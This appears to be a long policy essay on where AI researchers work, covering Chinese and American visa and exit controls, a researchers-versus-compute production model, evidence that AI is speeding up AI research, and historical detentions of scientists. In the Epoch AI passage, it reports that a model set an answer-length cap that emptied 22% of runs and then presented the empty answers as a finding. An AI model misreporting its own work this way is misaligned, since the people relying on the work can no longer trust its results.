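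In Johnston and Zegart's study, by contrast, 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. But DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so a list of its authors leaves out nearly everyone who went to America and stayed, and the 70.3% can't be read as a return rate. Nor is the 87% a stay rate for new graduates. A doctoral student at the University of Texas, quoted in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, guessed that 70% of the AI researchers around him stay and 30% go back. This is only one person's impression, but it concerns the younger group that neither study measures.

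China's lead in AI researchers comes mainly from people who did not emigrate, and much less from émigrés coming home. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions. The larger Carnegie sample shows the same pattern. In that sample, 69% of authors with a Chinese first degree were working in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

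### Thirty to one

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, cites the same Carnegie research as finding that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. This ratio seems to show that hardly anyone goes back. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes it as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America, which sounds like a comparison of moves in a single year.

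The ratio seems to compare Chinese-trained researchers working in America with American-trained researchers working in China. Carnegie's percentages imply that about 4,170 of its authors worked in China and that about 4,040 of those had taken their first degree there, which leaves about 130 foreign-trained authors. At most 1,800 Chinese-trained authors worked in the United States, so a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean at most 60 American-trained authors in China. That is a plausible share of the 130, though all these numbers are approximate because of rounding.

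On that reading, Yang does not count as having moved to China, because he earned his first degree there. The ratio shows that China attracts very few foreigners, but does not measure how many Chinese researchers return.

According to The News International, the share of researchers in America with a Chinese first degree also rose by four percentage points. China can keep a larger share of the researchers it trains and still supply more of America's because it trains so many. In the sample, 57% of all authors had Chinese first degrees, compared with 13% who had American ones.

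### American visas since 2025

The $100,000 fee on new H-1B hires applies mainly to recruits living abroad, because the immigration service later said that people already in the country who were changing from a student visa were exempt. The fee is small for a frontier laboratory. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, notes that leading researchers have received pay offers worth more than $100 million. A university department or a new company, however, might not be able to afford the fee.

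The government also changed the lottery for new H-1B visas, which it holds because employers request far more than the 85,000 available each year. All entrants used to have an equal chance, but since February 2026 the odds have depended on how an applicant's pay compares with others' in the same occupation. Kraus points out that a well-paid event planner could therefore have better odds than a young AI engineer who earns more. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the change would raise the median salary of successful applicants by only 3%.

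Other measures affect students, on whom the supply of new researchers depends. Stanford HAI finds that people without permanent residence in America earned 67% of the country's master's degrees and 55% of its doctorates in AI software fields in 2024. In 2025 the administration proposed that students should have to apply for an extension to stay longer than four years, and most doctorates take longer than four years. In a survey that Kraus cites, 18% of foreign students who planned to do a doctorate and stay said they would definitely not have come under such a rule, and another 31% said they probably would not have. People do not always do what they say in surveys, and early figures for 2025 suggested a milder fall in enrolment than some observers had expected.

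A 2020 order by President Trump still keeps graduate students from Chinese universities with links to the military out of the United States. Ma argued for its repeal in the Washington Post in November 2026. The June 2025 travel ban shut out most Iranians, whose universities had long sent engineers to American doctoral programmes.

Wealthy applicants can now apply through the Gold Card, which costs $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee. But those born in India or China may still wait years, because American law limits how many green cards (permits for permanent residence) can go to people from any one country. Kraus estimates that about a third of elite AI researchers come from those two countries.

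### Citizenship, family and employers

None of these studies records citizenship. Carnegie's researchers use the country of a person's first degree instead, so "Chinese-origin" covers both a professor who became American in 2010 and a student who arrived last autumn. In a crisis, the professor would have the right to enter the United States but would need a visa to return to China, because China does not recognise dual nationality and he lost his Chinese citizenship when he became American. The student could return to China if there were flights, but would need an official's approval to re-enter the United States and might have no right to enter any other country.

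Many people at frontier laboratories in America are in one of these positions. 凤凰网 cites an Economist analysis that found 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. It also cites a leaked list in which half the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. There are no public figures on how many of them are citizens, permanent residents or visa holders.

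Some Chinese researchers in the United States are already wary of leaving the country in case officials do not let them back in, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The article also describes Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google, in part because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. He could change employers without leaving the country, but doing so might be much harder if the two governments were at war.

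Family can matter more than any job offer. Marc Bloch would not leave France without his sons, and many Chinese researchers today have a similar tie to their parents in China. Those in their twenties and thirties grew up under the one-child policy, so they may have no sibling there to help if their parents fall ill. Visiting China has also become riskier because the country introduced new exit restrictions in September 2026.

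Visa holders also depend on their employers. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor a visa, change to a different status or leave. The worker's spouse and children face the same deadline. This rule works only if other companies are hiring and the immigration service is open. If a war or a pandemic closed several laboratories at once, some of the country's most skilled people could lose the right to stay within two months, unless the government suspended the rule. Permanent residents would not face that deadline, so Indian and Chinese researchers, who wait years for green cards, are exposed for longer than colleagues from other countries.

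## What researchers are worth when chips are scarce and AI does research

If a catastrophe closed several American laboratories, other governments could offer the staff residence permits and salaries within days, but few could offer them many chips. The researchers' value to those governments would depend on how far skilled people can make up for missing compute and how much of their work AI systems can do without them.

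### A formula for researchers and chips

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. A common one is

R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is research output, L is the number of researchers, C is compute, and a is the weight on researchers, between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of chips, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more chips per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case having more of one is little use without more of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = L^a × C^(1−a).

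Suppose a is 0.5, and L, C and R all equal 1 the day before a catastrophe. The country then loses nine-tenths of its compute and doubles its researchers by taking in refugees. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and R falls to 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/0.1), or 0.19.

| σ | Output after the loss, same researchers | Output after the loss, twice the researchers | Gain from doubling | Gain from doubling with compute intact |
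|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 5% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 73% | 46% |

σ makes little difference to what the newcomers add while compute is intact, but a great deal of difference after the loss. To return to its old output, the country would need nearly three times its original number of researchers if σ is 2, and ten times if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it could not get past a fifth of its old output, however many people it recruited.

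R measures progress in methods, which are only part of what makes a model better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute that laboratories use for experiments from the compute they use to run models and train new ones. A country that lost nine-tenths of its chips would have to train much smaller models, even if its research slowed only a little.

### Estimates of σ

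Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Their main estimate was 2.58, which makes researchers and chips strong substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

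The two estimates conflict because models grew so quickly. The price of a unit of computation fell steeply relative to pay, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if cheap chips could replace people. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay, because each experiment needed far more computation. Measured per experiment, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not replace it with staff.

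Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends on changes in headcount. The first estimate is sensitive to how they priced compute. Another pricing method gave 0.89, just below the value of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. In the worked example, the country keeps 82% of its old output if σ is 2.58, 39% if it is 0.89, and 10% if it is zero.

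A σ of 2.58 also cannot hold for a very large loss of chips. With a at 0.5, it implies that the original researchers would still produce about a third of their old output with no chips. They could prove theorems and plan experiments, but they could not test new training methods.

An experiment counts as near-frontier only relative to the models a laboratory is training, so the estimate near zero is less discouraging than it seems. If a country's research and training compute both fall to a tenth, it can run as many experiments as before at the scale of the smaller models it can now train. Its researchers would lack compute for experiments mainly if they tried to keep up with a rival whose data centres had survived.

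By the figures given earlier, China has about a seventh of America's compute and 1.2 times as many authors at the leading machine-learning conference. In 2025 it released 30 notable models to America's 50, or 60%. With equal weights on compute and researchers, the formula predicts 26% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 54% if it is 2. This is only weak evidence for a high σ, because Chinese laboratories can also learn from published American work and rent chips abroad, and a count of notable models does not measure their quality.

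Later writers have mostly assumed a value for σ instead of estimating one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which sets σ at 1 and gives researchers slightly more weight than compute. Under this model, output in the worked example would fall to 52% of its old level.

### How much of the research AI already does

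The best evidence on whether AI is replacing researchers comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

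Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Still, the result surprised some well-informed sceptics. Earlier in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast (Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*). He had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

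If the pace of AI progress has doubled, researchers must be getting more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a model's abilities depend on both methods and training compute, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

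Cotra's calculation depends on σ being 1. If σ were 0.5 and the weights were those of the worked example, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of research on a fixed stock of chips. A larger speed-up would mean either that σ is higher or that the company had also added chips. Tadepalli argues for added chips, because a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. On that assumption, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute used for research.

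Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), which draws on Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts can be reconciled, because the 88% includes both changes for which an engineer spent a minute giving directions and changes for which an engineer rewrote most of the code.

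The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees, which the group still counts as failure. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra capped answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported the empty answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that no model met the employee standard on any task. But Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, up from 65% for its predecessor in October, which is a very fast improvement if the two rounds are comparable.

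Models that fail all of Epoch's tasks could still be speeding up Anthropic's research, because an expert can use a flawed draft. Someone who knows what an experiment should look like would notice that 22% of the answers were empty, correct the limit and finish sooner than by working alone. At this stage, AI probably makes experienced researchers more productive without making them unnecessary. AI may be worse for beginners, whose usual work is the coding and data analysis that models do best.

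### The case that people remain scarce

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, which AI takes over one by one. The remaining human tasks limit how fast research can go. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. In such a lab, a second person who can do the human part is extremely valuable. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still choose the research goals, and this may be one of the last tasks AI takes over.

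A shortage of chips could also make tacit knowledge more valuable. A laboratory that can run only ten large experiments a year would gain a lot from someone who can rule out five of them from experience. A model trained on published papers would probably lack that experience. The production function leaves out the benefit of experience because it treats all researchers as identical.

Companies evidently believe that people are scarce. Fortune (2026) reported in June that researchers' departures had raised doubts about whether Google DeepMind could win the AI race, even though few laboratories have more compute. Google released its Gemini 4 models that autumn, and Argon scored above the company's previous trend. But most of the work may have been done before they left, so neither the doubts nor the release shows how much the researchers mattered.

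This case becomes stronger if the models survive but most data centres do not, because AI workers need chips too. Whitfill and Wu show how to include AI workers in a laboratory's labour, by adding the number of AI copies it can run to its human staff. Suppose AI supplies nine-tenths of a laboratory's labour, so the staff count as 1 and the AI copies as 9. Doubling the staff raises total labour from 10 to 11. If the laboratory loses nine-tenths of its chips, the AI copies count as only 0.9, and doubling the staff raises the total from 1.9 to 2.9. With σ at 1, doubling the staff raises research output by 5% before the loss and by 24% after it.

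Even with twice the staff, the laboratory would produce only 17% of its old output, compared with 45% in the first example, because most of its workforce was AI that disappeared with the chips. A country whose research depends heavily on AI would therefore lose more research output if its data centres were damaged, and would have more reason to want human researchers afterwards.

### The case that compute matters more

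Scarce compute may limit how useful researchers' skills are, as well as how many experiments they can run. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress in AI software may come from a few methods that help more as training runs get larger. A researcher who knows how to keep a training run stable across 100,000 chips has a rare skill, but a country with 2,000 chips has little use for it. According to Decrypt, Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

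The bombed German departments that Waldinger studied could rebuild, but a country that lost its chips might be unable to replace them. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so a war there could make the shortage last for years.

However, a country with a very large stock of chips would still have many after losing nine-tenths of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the computing capacity of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. A tenth of that would be 170,000, about eighty times the 2,048 comparable chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024. Epoch also finds that most AI compute probably belongs to organisations other than the frontier developers, so a government that lost its leading laboratories' data centres might be able to take over others. Scattered chips are poorly suited to training one large model, but they can run existing models and small experiments. A damaged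 AI power might therefore have more use for frontier researchers than an undamaged country that had never bought many chips.

If trained models survive, the country does not have to replace them at once, so the shortage of training compute hurts less at first. But researchers cannot run experiments on chips that are running models for hospitals or power companies. For a government that wants better models than the ones it has, compute is probably the tighter limit. The evidence for a high σ comes from companies whose supply of chips was growing, and none of them had to work with a tenth of its usual supply.

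### The case that models make both less important

After a catastrophe, most governments would want working AI more than new AI research. They would need help running hospitals, repairing power grids and writing software, and an existing model could provide it without being improved. Unlike a rocket engineer, the model can be copied by anyone who has its files. Officials would not have to keep a scientist's family comfortable on an island or persuade him to share his best ideas. Capturing researchers to deny them to a rival would also achieve less if the rival already had the same model.

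A similar argument applies to research if models keep improving at their recent pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That does not mean they do eight times as much useful research. But Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. If models soon do the whole job, a country with enough chips could add thousands of AI researchers without admitting any refugees.

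Without large data centres, that country would lose its thousands of AI researchers but could keep the model. A single server with eight high-end chips can run some of the largest models whose files are public, and it uses about ten kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles. One server could support an engineering team or a small hospital, but not a research programme. The most capable models may be out of reach because their owners keep the files on their own machines, so a government could get them only through the company or by theft. A country with a few servers and a public model would need a frontier researcher less than it would need technicians who could keep the servers running through power cuts and without spare parts.

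## How states recruit, hold and coerce AI researchers

Governments still treat researchers as important, even now that AI models can do some of their work. China now decides whether some of its AI specialists may travel abroad, while Britain, Canada and the European Union are spending public money to attract foreign scientists. In a catastrophe, officials would probably turn first to existing laws and schemes, because new ones take months to set up.

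### Kapitsa and Qian

The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge since 1921, and the Royal Society had built a laboratory there for him. He kept his Soviet citizenship and visited home almost every year. In September 1934, as he was preparing to return to England, Soviet officials told him he could not leave. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) reconstructs what happened next, largely from Kapitsa's letters.

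Kapitsa's wife returned to their children in Cambridge and appealed for his release for a year, then gave up and took the children to the Soviet Union. Secret police followed him openly, and his closest colleagues told him in private that they approved of his detention. He had no equipment and did no research for two years. He considered moving into physiology, but officials objected, perhaps because they suspected him of avoiding work that would help Soviet industry. The government built him an institute in Moscow and, with help from his old professor, Ernest Rutherford, bought the equipment from his Cambridge laboratory.

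In 1937 Kapitsa discovered there that very cold liquid helium flows without friction, according to the Kapitza Institute's *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitza*, and he later won a Nobel Prize. He was already preparing experiments with liquid helium in Cambridge in 1934, so the detention should not get credit for the discovery. But he did excellent work for the government holding him once it had given him his own institute and instruments. He was less useful for weapons. In 1945 he joined the committee running the Soviet atomic project, quarrelled with its head, Lavrenty Beria, and asked Stalin to release him from the committee. He lost his institute the following year. He did not travel abroad again until 1965, according to EBSCO.

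The detention also gave other Soviet scientists a reason to stay away. George Gamow, a theorist who had left in 1933 and had warned Kapitsa not to visit, settled in the United States. In 1936 the Academy of Sciences demanded that the chemist Vladimir Ipatieff come home after six years abroad, but he stayed in America, where he helped develop high-octane aviation fuel. Kozhevnikov thinks that Kapitsa would soon have had to choose between the two countries anyway, because the Soviet Union was cutting most of its scientific ties with the West.

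The United States also held a scientist, Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket researcher at Caltech who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany on behalf of the United States to question Wernher von Braun, and in 1949 he decided to apply for American citizenship. On 6 June 1950, FBI agents told him that parties he had attended years earlier had been Communist Party meetings, and he lost his security clearance. Two weeks later he decided to go back to China, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The forgotten 'spy' case of a rocket scientist*.

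American officials then refused to let Qian leave. He spent five years effectively under house arrest, although he could still teach, until the United States released him in 1955 in exchange for 11 American prisoners in China, according to the Linda Hall Library. The delay made his knowledge of American weapons out of date, and Soviet ministries later hoped that delay would do the same to what their German specialists knew. But during those years he also wrote a textbook on engineering cybernetics, a field that Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)* credits him with establishing. Within about a year of his return, he was directing Chinese missile research.

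It is hard to say how much Qian sped up the Chinese programme, because the Soviet Union was also supplying missiles and advisers until 1960. It is clearer that American officials made a mistake when they treated Qian, who wanted to become an American, as a security risk. By doing so they gave China a rocket scientist, though they delayed this by holding him for five years.

### China's exit controls

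China has long made nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms ask permission to go abroad. Since 2025 it has extended such controls to private AI companies, but only one of the main steps is in published law.

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | DeepSeek researchers have to hand in their passports | Anonymous sources |
| March 2026 | Officials bar two founders of Manus from leaving China | Anonymous sources |
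| May 2026 | Selected staff at private AI firms need approval to travel abroad | Anonymous sources |
| 15 September 2026 | State Council Order No. 841 takes effect | Published law |
| September 2026 | Some of their spouses and children need approval too | Anonymous sources |

It is unclear whether the government ordered DeepSeek's travel restrictions. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, they applied to employees working on AI models, when the company had about 130 staff. NDTV, citing The Information, says DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports. An employer might do that just to stop rivals from hiring its people. But around the same time, Chinese officials were advising AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, partly for fear that American authorities might detain them as bargaining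 chips.

Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it in 2025 for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to three people the Financial Times interviewed (Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026)). Both men lived in Singapore, so the government could stop them from leaving only because they had gone back, as Kapitsa had. In April China ordered Meta to undo the purchase. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that by September the founding team was running the company again.

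The travel approval rule of May 2026 covers people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, officials choose them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. Before then, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission.

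Order No. 841 is easier to examine, because Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the main articles in Chinese and English. Under Article 4, officials can stop Chinese citizens from leaving on three grounds:

- The police have detained them for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts from six months to three years.
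- They have broken the law abroad in a way that harms national security or interests. The ban again lasts from six months to three years, starting when they return to China.
- They have broken rules on exporting or importing technology, or similar rules, in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another national department decides.

The technology ground matters most for AI researchers and is also the most open-ended. Officials need to show only that harm is possible, and *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) points out that the order sets no time limit for this kind of ban. Article 6 requires officials to give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so someone could first learn of a ban at the airport.

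The order is narrower than the reported practice. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, conclude that officials cannot use Article 4 against people solely because of their occupation or employer, since there must also be a violation. A DeepSeek researcher who has broken no rule should therefore be free to go on holiday abroad, yet the anonymous reports describe such people waiting for approval. Officials may be relying on an older law, which lets national departments stop anyone whose departure they think may endanger national security or interests. If so, the new order did not create the power to hold AI researchers. But CISTEC, a Japanese export-control organisation, says the order provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one on the Manus founders.

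A violation may also be easy to commit. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation abroad, or remote access to a company's systems, could count as exporting controlled technology. They single out employees who join foreign competitors and core teams that relocate. China's internet regulator has tried to reassure the public that the order targets people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). As of 6 November, Hamamoto had found no reported case of the order being used (*China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, 2026).

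Article 4 does not mention relatives, but on 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now needed approval even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarising the report, notes that this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every family. A parent whose children must stay behind is much more likely to return from a conference. Family similarly kept Marc Bloch in France.

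Decrees from April 2026 also allow China to impose exit bans on employees of foreign companies that help enforce foreign sanctions against it, according to The Jerusalem Post. An American AI company that refused Chinese customers because of US sanctions might therefore hesitate to send employees to China.

### American rules on people

American export law restricts what people share and whom they work for, but mostly doesn't restrict their travel. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The company may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese engineer a design that a German colleague can work on without one. Hamamoto notes that the rule exempts permanent residents and people with certain kinds of protected status, as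 well as fundamental research, which broadly means work that the researchers intend to publish.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department also began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before helping to develop or make advanced chips at factories in China. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Foreign suppliers quickly told their American staff to stop serving the affected factories. In 2023 the department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

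Under these rules, a Chinese engineer who gets a green card can work with controlled technology in America without a deemed-export licence, but then needs the US government's permission to help an advanced chip factory in China. Some people gave up US citizenship to keep their jobs in China. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, had become a Chinese citizen again by 2025, according to the company's filings. The permission requirement covers chip-making, not AI research in general, so it does not by itself stop an American from joining a Chinese AI laboratory.

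China has copied part of this approach. In October 2025 it announced its own deemed-export rule, in a package that also restricted rare earths, then suspended the package for a year. Hamamoto concludes that only China also controls whether people who have the technology can leave.

That is true of export law, but the American government still has the kind of power it used against Qian. Immigration regulations let officials stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy might use that person's scientific or technical training. The government can also revoke a citizen's passport if it believes the person's travel would seriously damage national security, a power the Supreme Court upheld in 1981. Officials rarely use either power against scientists today. In a war with China they could probably start using both again within days, so the two governments differ more in how they currently use their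 powers than in which powers they have.

### Paying people to come

For years, China mainly tried to bring its own scientists home. Its Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered them money, laboratories and housing. After American prosecutors began investigating participants, China stopped advertising the plan. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was offering housing subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $700,000.

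The best evidence on whether such offers work concerns the Thousand Talents branch for young scientists. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found in *Science* in 2023 that it attracted good researchers but generally not the very best, who already had secure positions abroad. After returning, the recruits led more publications than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, apparently because they had more money and larger teams. Such resources would matter even more in AI research, which depends on chips.

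In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without a Chinese employer to sponsor them. The visa was unpopular with Chinese graduates, who faced youth unemployment of nearly 19%. It also did little about the language barrier, internet restrictions and other obstacles that keep foreign AI researchers away. China's exit controls may now deter some of them too, because they can't be sure that Chinese colleagues will be able to attend meetings abroad.

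Other governments saw an opportunity to recruit researchers when the United States cut research funding and made visas harder to get. In May 2025 the European Union announced €500 million over three years for its Choose Europe programme. Britain followed with a £54 million fund that it expected to pay for 60 to 80 researchers and their teams. That November, Canada budgeted C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers over about a decade.

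These sums would give a university chemist a laboratory and several years of salaries, but they are small for frontier AI. The top pay offers there are $100 million or more, so the whole Choose Europe budget would pay for about five researchers, with nothing left for chips. Europe's planned publicly supported AI data centres, some with around 100,000 chips, might attract more frontier researchers than its grants do.

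Countries can recruit much faster with visas than with money. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 people who held American H-1B visas, without requiring a job offer, and filled every place within two days. A government can therefore quickly find thousands of skilled workers willing to apply if they already live in a neighboring country. Not all of them would necessarily move, since many wanted the permit as insurance in case they lost an American job.

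### Project Paperclip 2.0

The American government has no office to identify foreign scientists and persuade them to come. It leaves this to universities and companies. Jeremy Neufeld, director of immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, sets out a plan to change that in rebuilding.tech's *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*.

Under his plan, a new Office of Talent Assessment in the Defense or State Department would ask government laboratories which foreign researchers they most admired. It would keep a database of the names, check each person for security risks, and send scouts to approach them. Congress would reserve 80 green cards a year for the researchers the office chose, with more for their families. The office would also help recruits find jobs, homes and schools.

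Neufeld thinks some of this could start without Congress. The Defense Department can already sponsor up to 100 people on a special visa for its joint research projects, but in recent years it has used only about 30% of those places. Officials could also write letters supporting applications for existing visas. He adds that American recruiters in the original Paperclip did better once they sent Germans to talk to the people they wanted to recruit.

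Neufeld's main example of a missed opportunity is Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer with a doctorate from MIT. Arıkan returned to Turkey in 1987 and in 2009 published polar codes, a method of correcting errors in data that the Chinese company Huawei later used in its work on 5G mobile networks. Neufeld argues that the United States could have denied China its lead in 5G by recruiting Arıkan. But a talent office would have had to recognise his promise more than twenty years before he published the method. He also published it openly, so Huawei could have read it just as easily if he had been living in the United States.

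The case is a better argument for admitting many promising people than for choosing 80. Hans Bethe's career in the 1930s showed that experts can easily underrate someone whose best work is still to come. Neufeld's office would be more useful when officials had better information, for instance if a well-known laboratory abroad had just closed and its senior staff were looking for somewhere to go. The 80 green cards a year would cover only a small part of such a group, which might number several hundred. But an office with an up-to-date list and staff who knew how to speed up a visa could save weeks that the rescue committees of 1933 spent writing letters.

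### Evacuating Taiwan's chip engineers

Most public discussion of rescuing technical staff in a war concerns Taiwan, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in the US Army War College's journal, *Parameters*, that Taiwan make itself less worth conquering by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. They also wanted the United States and its allies to plan to evacuate the engineers who ran the factories quickly and give them refuge.

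In October 2022 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led American officials to step up planning for a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. In the worst case, the report said, they would consider evacuating the island's most skilled chip engineers. Taiwan's government denied that such a plan existed. Chen Ming-tong, then head of its National Security Bureau, told legislators that people suggesting this did not understand how TSMC worked. Its factories depend on machines, materials and services from many countries, so China could not run them simply by capturing them.

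The argument that Chinese troops could not make chips with TSMC's buildings also counts against evacuation, because it implies that American companies could not make many with only its engineers. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and sent over hundreds of experienced Taiwanese staff, but did not start volume production until late 2024. That was in peacetime, with its suppliers and home factories still working. Engineers who arrived after a war had destroyed those factories would have nowhere to order many of the parts.

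An airlift would itself be hard to carry out. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, and outsiders could not easily identify the few thousand who matter most. Missiles or a blockade might close the airports before officials had agreed on a list. Taiwan might also need its engineers to stay so that fighting-age men don't lose heart, since evacuating its most valuable workers would suggest that the government expected to lose. Or it might bar men of fighting age from leaving, engineers included, as Ukraine did.

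Denying China the engineers' help is a more realistic aim than rebuilding TSMC in America. Even if the engineers spent years in America without a factory to run, they would not be helping China to repair one. They would also preserve knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect to decay within a generation or two. An AI laboratory would be easier to move than TSMC, provided that someone abroad has enough chips, because it has far fewer people and can send its models electronically.

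### Killing scientists

Governments have also killed scientists who worked for their enemies. In August 1943 British bombers attacked the German rocket centre at Peenemünde, aiming partly at the staff housing. They killed Walter Thiel, who led the development of the V-2's engine, but von Braun survived and most of the dead were foreign labourers. Historians' estimates of the delay to the V-2 range from a few weeks to about two months.

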